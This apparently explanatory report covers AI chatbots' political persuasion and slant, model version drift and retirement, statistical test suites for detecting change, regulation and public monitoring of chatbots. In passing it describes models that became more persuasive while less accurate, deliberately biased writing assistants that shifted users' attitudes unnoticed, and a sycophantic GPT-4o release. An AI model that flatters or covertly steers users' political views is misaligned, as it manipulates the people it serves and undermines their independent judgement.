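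*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports much larger experiments, with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A conversation with GPT-4.5 moved opinions by 10.5 points on a 100-point scale, compared with about seven for a written message from the same model. With GPT-4o, between 36 and 42 percent of the effect remained a month later. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than half a point on average, while telling a model to focus on facts and evidence added 2.3 points.

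Given the same persuasion instructions, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 8.6 points and the March 2025 version by 11.8. The share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower in the later version. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the difference to OpenAI's post-training, since they believe the two versions are the same size. A model can therefore become more persuasive and less accurate while keeping the same name, and a test of whether it leans left or right would not detect the change.

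In all these experiments, the researchers told the models to persuade people. Participants in Lin and colleagues' study knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would sit through long, fact-filled political arguments outside a survey. The results show what a company or campaign could do with a chatbot, but they don't show what happens when someone asks an ordinary question.

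Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, studied a situation closer to ordinary chatbot use. They gave 1,912 Americans short accounts of two historical events, the Seattle General Strike of 1919 and the 1968 student protests that led to ethnic studies departments. Some participants read summaries from Wikipedia, and others read accurate summaries by GPT-4o with a default, liberal or conservative framing. Everyone then answered questions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

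| Summary | Average opinion | Effect compared with Wikipedia (Cohen's d) |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 | −0.13 |

Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. If opinions follow a bell curve, a d of 0.14 means a randomly chosen reader of the default summary would be more liberal than a randomly chosen Wikipedia reader about 54 percent of the time. With no effect, it would be 50 percent.

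This is the best direct evidence that a model's ordinary slant can influence people, but it is limited. The default effect was statistically significant for the whole sample but not for liberals, moderates or conservatives separately. The comparison also measures GPT-4o's difference from Wikipedia, which may have its own slant. The researchers asked for opinions right after the reading and report no follow-up, so it is not known how long the effect lasted.

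Karell told AlphaGalileo, in *AI's hidden bias*, that the effects are modest but could compound if someone often uses chatbots for factual information. That is possible, but readers could also get used to a chatbot's framing and discount it. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* describes another way small biases could grow. In its simulations, AI systems that slightly altered what people wrote and read on a social network shifted the whole group's opinions, but simulations are not evidence that this has happened.

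People may not be able to discount a slant even when they know about it. beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?* reproduces the summary of a study in which participants wrote with the help of deliberately biased AI. Their attitudes moved towards the AI's position more than those of participants who read similar suggestions as ordinary text. Most did not notice the bias or its influence, and warning them before or after the task did not reduce the effect. Fisher and colleagues cite similar evidence that biased models can sway political decisions even when users know about the bias. This is a problem for the two approximations that rely on transparency, because an answer labelled as leaning left or right may still sway users.

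## What should users, developers and regulators expect?

Warnings and labels may do little to protect people from a slanted answer, so users need a way to check the answer itself. Nobody can check every answer, so it helps to know which ones are likely to vary. The wording of almost any answer will vary, but the content varies most when several answers are acceptable, as with a disputed policy, or when the answer depends on something outside the model, such as search results or notes about the user. A settled fact that is common in the training text, such as the number of US senators, should be the same nearly every time. A registration deadline is less reliable, because states change deadlines and the chatbot may have found an old page. Voters should confirm deadlines, polling places and eligibility with the election office, even if the chatbot's answers are consistent.

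### How a user can check an answer

The simplest check is to ask the question again in a new chat, so that the first answer can't influence the second. If a chatbot gives a one-sided answer to the photo-identification question one time in five, three attempts will all look balanced about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51), and ten attempts will all look balanced about once in nine. A few repeats can reveal that answers vary, but they can't establish that a chatbot is reliably balanced. Agreement between repeats isn't evidence of accuracy either, since a chatbot that has the wrong deadline may give it every time.

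A user can check for political slant by asking for a 200-word case for requiring photo identification to vote, then asking for a 200-word case against it in a new chat. The chatbot may be slanted if it refuses only one request, adds warnings to only one essay, or develops four arguments for one side and one for the other. The two requests have to be worded alike, which "Why is voter ID racist?" and "Why is voter ID sensible?" are not, because only the first contains an accusation. Even with matching requests, one essay may be weaker because the evidence for that side is weaker. Two equally good essays also don't show how the chatbot answers when it isn't told which side to argue, so it helps to ask directly about voter ID too, without hinting at the hoped-for answer.

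Memory is harder to check by hand. The user can ask the same question twice with memory on and twice with it off, as the Princeton researchers did, but the average effect they found was far too small to notice in four answers. The user will notice only an obvious effect, such as an answer that mentions their trade union.

Opening the sources a chatbot cites is probably the most useful way to check its factual claims. The cited page may not contain the claim, may date from two elections ago, or may belong to a site that looks like a local newspaper but has covered only one candidate. But the links don't show which pages the search left out, and an answer can be one-sided even if every source it cites is sound.

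These checks can show that a chatbot has changed since last month only if the user kept last month's answer, along with the exact question, the date, the model's displayed name and the memory and search settings. Even then, comparing one old answer with one new one proves very little. The provider's release notes can help explain a suspected change. For example, OpenAI announced on August 18, 2026 that it had updated its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, to clarify how they should handle false or unsupported premises. That could affect the reply to a question that assumes widespread voter fraud. However, the notice describes OpenAI's intentions rather than a measured change in ChatGPT's answers, and providers don't announce every change.

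### What providers promise developers

A developer who builds a voter-information service on someone else's model has more control than a ChatGPT user, because the developer can request a fixed version. The meaning of "fixed" depends on the provider. OpenAI says on its *GPT-6 Astra* page that it offers snapshots so that "performance and behavior remain consistent", but the page lists only one name for that model, and it has no date. Anthropic promises more specifically that it does not update the weights or configuration of an existing model name. Google promises only that stable models usually don't change.

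Every fixed version also has an end date. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, unless safety or compliance requires it to act faster. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models. It also lists a date before which it won't retire each current model, generally about a year after release. For Claude Opus 5.5, released on September 22, 2026, that date is September 22, 2027.

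| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise for a fixed version | Consistent performance and behaviour | Same weights and configuration | Usually no change |
| Names that can move to a newer model | chat-latest, which OpenAI updates regularly | Short aliases of older models, such as claude-opus-4-5 | "Latest" aliases, with two weeks' notice by email |
| Minimum notice of retirement | Six months, or three for specialised variants | 60 days | Two weeks for previews |
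| Requests after retirement | Fail | Fail | Often go to another model |

Each company's promises apply only to its own service. Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for the Claude models they operate, so the same snapshot can disappear on different days on different services. According to Google Cloud's *Model versions* page, Google sets a stable model's retirement date only once the next stable version is out, and requests to a retired model typically fail. On the Gemini API, the endpoint service described in the table, Google has instead been sending such requests to a replacement model. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which reproduces Google's announcements, lists two recent cases.

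| Model | Notice | End date | Days | What happens to requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | June 11, 2026 | December 11, 2026 | 183 | They fail |
| GPT-4.1 | October 14, 2026 | January 14, 2027 | 92 | They fail |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 30, 2026 | November 30, 2026 | 61 | They fail |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | November 2, 2026 | December 1, 2026 | 29 | Gemini 3.8 Flash answers |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December 1, 2026 | December 15, 2026 | 14 | Gemini 4 Carbon answers |

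Providers don't always follow their own notice policies. OpenAI gave three months' notice for GPT-4.1 rather than six, and its page gives no reason. Google announced on February 26, 2026 that it would shut down Gemini 3 Pro Preview on March 9, which is 11 days' notice instead of the promised minimum of two weeks. In September, Google wrote that the Gemini 2.5 models were not deprecated and would stay available "until further notice". It gave that notice for Gemini 2.5 Pro about six weeks later.

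Gemini 4 Argon will have been available for an even shorter time. Google released it on October 13 as its most capable model, for general use, and will start sending its requests to another model nine weeks later. A developer who chose it in October for a service that had to behave the same way all winter will have to retest the whole service before Christmas.

For anyone worried about drift, a failed request is better than a redirected one. When Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4.5, every program that still used it got an error message, and its developer knew at once. Requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro can now return answers from a different model. The name in the developer's code is the same, so an app that nobody has touched since the summer may have started giving different political answers on December 1. (Some old requests will fail anyway, because the newer model doesn't accept certain settings.)

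Developers can reduce the risk by checking shutdown dates automatically. OpenAI's list of models includes any shutdown dates the company has set, so a program can check the list every night and warn its owner. OpenAI may also sell dedicated capacity to customers who need a model after its shutdown date.

### A test suite that stays the same

Developers still need to measure change, whatever a provider promises. They can use a fixed test suite, which is a saved set of prompts with a rule for scoring each answer. For the voter-information service, some prompts would ask about deadlines and eligibility, and the developer would score the answers against the state's rules. Others would come in matched pairs, such as one request for the case for photo identification and another for the case against it. A few would be requests that the service should refuse, mixed with similar ones that it should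 answer.

The developer runs the whole suite once to get a baseline, then again on a schedule and before every change to the service. The prompts should go through the complete service, including its instructions and search, because testing the endpoint alone would miss a fault in either. The developer should keep the full answers and any retrieved pages as well as the scores. If the state moves a deadline, the developer has to update the answer key, or the suite will mark the chatbot's correct new date as wrong.

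The grader has to stay the same too. If a developer uses an AI model to grade the answers and calls it through an alias, the scores may change when the provider points the alias to another model, even though the chatbot hasn't changed. Using a snapshot as the grader avoids this until the provider retires the snapshot. The developer can then have the new grader rescore a sample of the old answers to see how much of any difference in scores comes from the grader.

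Providers can also disrupt a test suite by changing the tools around it. Anthropic removed the temperature setting from the version of its API dated October 21, 2026, so a suite that sets the temperature to zero gets an error in that version and needs a new baseline without the setting. OpenAI scheduled a shutdown of its service for storing and running such tests for November 30, 2026, and told customers to move to another tool, Promptfoo. Developers should therefore keep their prompts, answers and scores in their own files.

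### How many test cases are enough?

Suppose the service answered 94 percent of the cases correctly in March, and the developer wants to know if accuracy falls to 90 percent. The number of independent cases needed in each month is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracy rates, 0.94 and 0.90. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5 percent, so an unchanged service will trigger a false alarm in 5 percent of comparisons. The 0.84 sets the power, the chance of detecting a real fall of this size, at 80 percent. The terms in square brackets are 0.0564 + 0.09 = 0.1464. Dividing by 0.04², or 0.0016, gives 91.5, and multiplying that by 2.8² gives 717. The developer needs about 720 cases in March and another 720 in April.

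The number depends mostly on the size of the fall, because the formula divides by the square of the difference.

| Accuracy falls from 94% to | Cases needed per period |
|---|---|
| 92% | about 2,550 |
| 90% | about 720 |
| 85% | about 180 |

With only 100 cases a month, the developer would detect a fall in accuracy to 90 percent about 18 percent of the time. Finding no change with a small suite is therefore weak evidence that nothing changed. The same applies to each topic within a large suite. If the 720 cases cover 12 topics equally, each topic has 60, and accuracy on a single topic would have to fall to roughly 76 percent before the developer had an 80 percent chance of noticing.

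The formula also assumes independent cases. Asking 72 questions ten times each produces 720 answers, but the result covers only those 72 questions and may not hold for other questions voters ask. Repeating questions helps measure run-to-run variation, but it doesn't replace asking a wider range of them.

With a fixed suite, the developer asks the same questions in both months and can look only at those whose result changed. The formula doesn't account for this advantage. Suppose 5 percent of the questions go from right to wrong and 1 percent go from wrong to right. Accuracy falls by the same four points, but a test on the paired results needs only about 290 questions. The advantage shrinks if the answers are erratic. If 9 percent go from right to wrong and 5 percent from wrong to right, the developer needs about 680 questions, close to the original number.

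Frequent testing also produces false alarms. At a 5 percent significance level, 52 weekly comparisons of an unchanged service would produce between two and three a year on average. A 1 percent level cuts this to about one every two years, but raises the number of cases required from 720 to about 1,070. Keeping the 5 percent level and rerunning the suite after each alarm before acting on it may require less testing.

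### What a fixed version leaves open

Using a fixed snapshot of a model doesn't prevent problems in the software around it. Claude Code got worse in the spring of 2026 while the model's weights stayed the same, and any service with its own instructions, filters and conversation history can go wrong in the same way. Anthropic says the bug that deleted Claude's reasoning had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of automated test. The bug appeared only after a user left a session idle for more than an hour, so tests that used only new conversations could not have caught it.

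Anthropic responded with changes that smaller developers can copy. It promised to run a broad set of tests for each model whenever it edits Claude Code's system prompt, and to keep removing lines one at a time to see what each one does. Changes that might make the model less capable will go through a waiting period and a gradual release. Anthropic also said that more of its staff would use the public version of the program. Using the public version might not have caught the deletion bug, because an unrelated display change hid the bug in most sessions, even when staff tested that version.

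Fixing a model's weights doesn't stop search results or the world from changing. A snapshot that correctly answered a question about state law in March will get it wrong after the law changes, unless the service supplies the new rule. Keeping the old model can also mean keeping its faults, including any political slant.

Self-hosting, which means running an open-weight model on machines the developer controls, solves some of these problems. Nobody else can replace the weights, retire the model or reroute the requests. The developer can also record log probabilities, keep the serving software unchanged and turn on a deterministic mode. This suits research that has to be repeatable years later, or an agency that must be able to reproduce an answer after a complaint.

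Using an open-weight model helps much less if the developer rents it from a hosting company, since most of the changes that Chauvin and colleagues detected were on endpoints of that kind. Developers also can't self-host the main models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, because those companies don't release them for download. A developer who self-hosts takes over work that the provider used to do, such as filtering and security updates. Each update can cause drift, though the developer at least knows when it was made.

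### Why a single test before release goes out of date

Chauvin and colleagues point out that regulators often assess a product for compliance once and then assume that the endpoint will keep serving the same model. That assumption seems risky, because in their own monitoring they found 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year. If changes happened at random at that rate, about 58 percent of endpoints would change at least once in the year after a test. The real risk varies a lot between companies, and many of the changes may not have affected the quality or balance of the answers, but a regulator that had tested only once would not know which results still applied.

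Regulators have more reason to worry about chat products, because a company can rewrite a system prompt in minutes. Testing more often helps detect lasting changes but not short ones. A regulator that tested on one random day every quarter would have had about a one-in-18 chance of seeing the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, which lasted about five days.

The law could instead require companies to report changes. Reporting every change would overwhelm the regulator with routine server updates, so the rule would probably cover only significant changes, and the company would decide which ones counted. Companies can misjudge this, as OpenAI did with the sycophantic GPT-4o. Reports would give outsiders the dates of known changes, which would make shifts in the answers much easier to explain, but they would leave out changes that the company had misjudged or failed to notice.

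Retiring a model also makes its past behavior harder to investigate. The US midterm elections were on November 3, 2026, and Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 from its own service on November 30. An official who wanted to check in December how the model handled election questions could no longer query it there. Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose access to models they need for comparisons. It has committed to preserving its models' weights long term and hopes to make past models available again, but has not set a date. In the meantime, a regulator could reasonably ask for access to retired snapshots.

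### What existing rules ask for

No major set of rules yet combines a test of political balance with a duty to repeat it when the chatbot changes.

The EU AI Act comes closest to regulating changes in chatbots. A high-risk system needs a new assessment if a company substantially modifies it after approval in a way the first assessment didn't plan for. Companies must also monitor high-risk systems after sale. These duties don't apply yet, and they won't cover most chatbots. A system intended to influence how people vote would count as high-risk, but a general chatbot that answers election questions usually would not. The Act doesn't require companies to tell users when a chatbot's political answers shift, and it sets no test of neutrality. Metaxa and Engler see more potential in the accompanying code of practice, which requires developers of large models to reduce the risk of harmful manipulation.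 This could include manipulating politically relevant answers.

By contrast, the US order on "woke AI" requires neutrality from the models that federal agencies buy but doesn't address stability. It also sets no method for measuring neutrality, so two agencies could judge the same model differently. Guidance that the White House budget office issued in December 2025 relies heavily on documents from the vendor, such as descriptions of the model and its acceptable uses, and on a way for users to report bad answers. An agency could have an accurate description of a model's training and still not know whether the model treats both parties' arguments equally well. To find out, it would have to run something like Anthropic's paired test itself and repeat it during the contract. The order covers only federal purchases, so it doesn't protect someone at home who asks ChatGPT about voting.

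China's rules require public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", not to be neutral between political views. Services that can influence public opinion must also undergo a security assessment. The state therefore decides which political answers are acceptable. A chatbot that repeated the government's position on Taiwan every time would be stable and compliant, but strongly slanted. Giving both sides of the dispute could break the rules, even though it would do well in a test of even-handedness.

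Metaxa and Engler cite a Brennan Center review of US state legislation on AI and elections, which found some proposed laws about election misinformation from chatbots but none that had passed. They expect more attempts to legislate, some sensible and some badly designed.

### The case for public monitoring

Metaxa and Engler propose recording chatbots' political answers before anyone agrees on the rules. They want researchers, governments, journalists and civil society groups to ask the major chatbots a wide range of political questions every day or week, indefinitely, and keep the answers. They argue for this partly because so many people now use these products. In a March 2026 poll, 46 percent of Americans said they used AI to get news at least occasionally. In another poll, from February, 39 percent of US voters said they were likely to use chatbots to learn about candidates or elections.

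They also argue that one-off audits don't suit chatbots, because chatbots are dynamic, ephemeral, embedded in other software and personalised (DEEP). Even the device can matter, because a phone may run a smaller model than the one in the cloud. Social scientists already track change in other fields, such as education, family finances and work, by surveying the same people for decades.

Cost is the most immediate obstacle. At the prices Dai and colleagues paid, running all their prompts 20 times every week would cost between $156,000 and $218,000 a year for GPT-5 alone, before adding other models, languages or devices. But they had models recite whole encyclopedia pages, and ordinary questions would cost less because they need much less text. A monitor could save more by running a small set of questions frequently and the full set only monthly or after an alarm from one of the cheap detection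 methods. This wouldn't work everywhere, because the cheap methods test endpoints and can miss a change in an app.

Researchers' access may be a harder problem to solve than cost. Metaxa and Engler want companies to offer cheaper research access, but they don't think researchers can rely on the companies' goodwill. Social media companies restricted access to their data over the years, and some took legal action to discourage research in the public interest. AI companies have similar reasons to avoid scrutiny. Metaxa and Engler therefore ask legislators for a safe harbour that would legally protect people who audit or monitor chatbots or study their users. They also argue that companies would benefit, because good evidence would help them improve their products and answer unfair criticism. That may be true of companies whose chatbots do well, but it is a poor reason to expect the others to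 cooperate.

A more serious objection is that a government that can punish a chatbot for being biased can use that power to impose its own bias. If officials decided that studies finding little voter fraud were partisan, a company could satisfy them by leaving the studies out, which would make the chatbot officially neutral but less accurate. Any party in power could do this. Critics and supporters of the Trump administration's order both have complaints about who decides what counts as neutral. Metaxa and Engler call the order "misguided and harmful", and they cite a prediction by Alexandra Givens, who heads the Center for Democracy and Technology, that laws may stop chatbots from giving information about reproductive health care. Supporters could reply that companies were already building their own politics into models that the public pays for.

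People who monitor chatbots for bias have political views too. Metaxa and Engler doubt that neutrality is clearly good for the public, because they consider echo chambers and misinformation more common on the political right. Many conservatives would reject that claim and have reason to distrust a bias score from anyone who relied on it.

The best protection is probably for monitors to publish their questions, the full answers, the dates and the settings, and let anyone who wants to score the answers do so. People who define bias as the share of one-sided answers and people who define it as distance from public opinion could then work from the same record. The record could also expose political pressure. If studies on voter fraud disappeared from a chatbot's answers in the week after a new rule took effect, readers could see the change, though the record would not prove that the rule caused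 it.

This works only if the monitor doesn't depend on the government it may embarrass. Metaxa and Engler suggest that foundations and universities share the work, and that a future administration revive the National Science Foundation's social science directorate and fund a program there. The need to revive it shows how insecure federal money can be. It would be safer to have several funders and to keep copies of the archive in more than one country. The choice of questions needs protection too, since a monitor can record every answer accurately and still give a slanted picture by asking only about subjects a chatbot handles badly. Researchers from different political camps could each contribute questions and settle the list before the first run.
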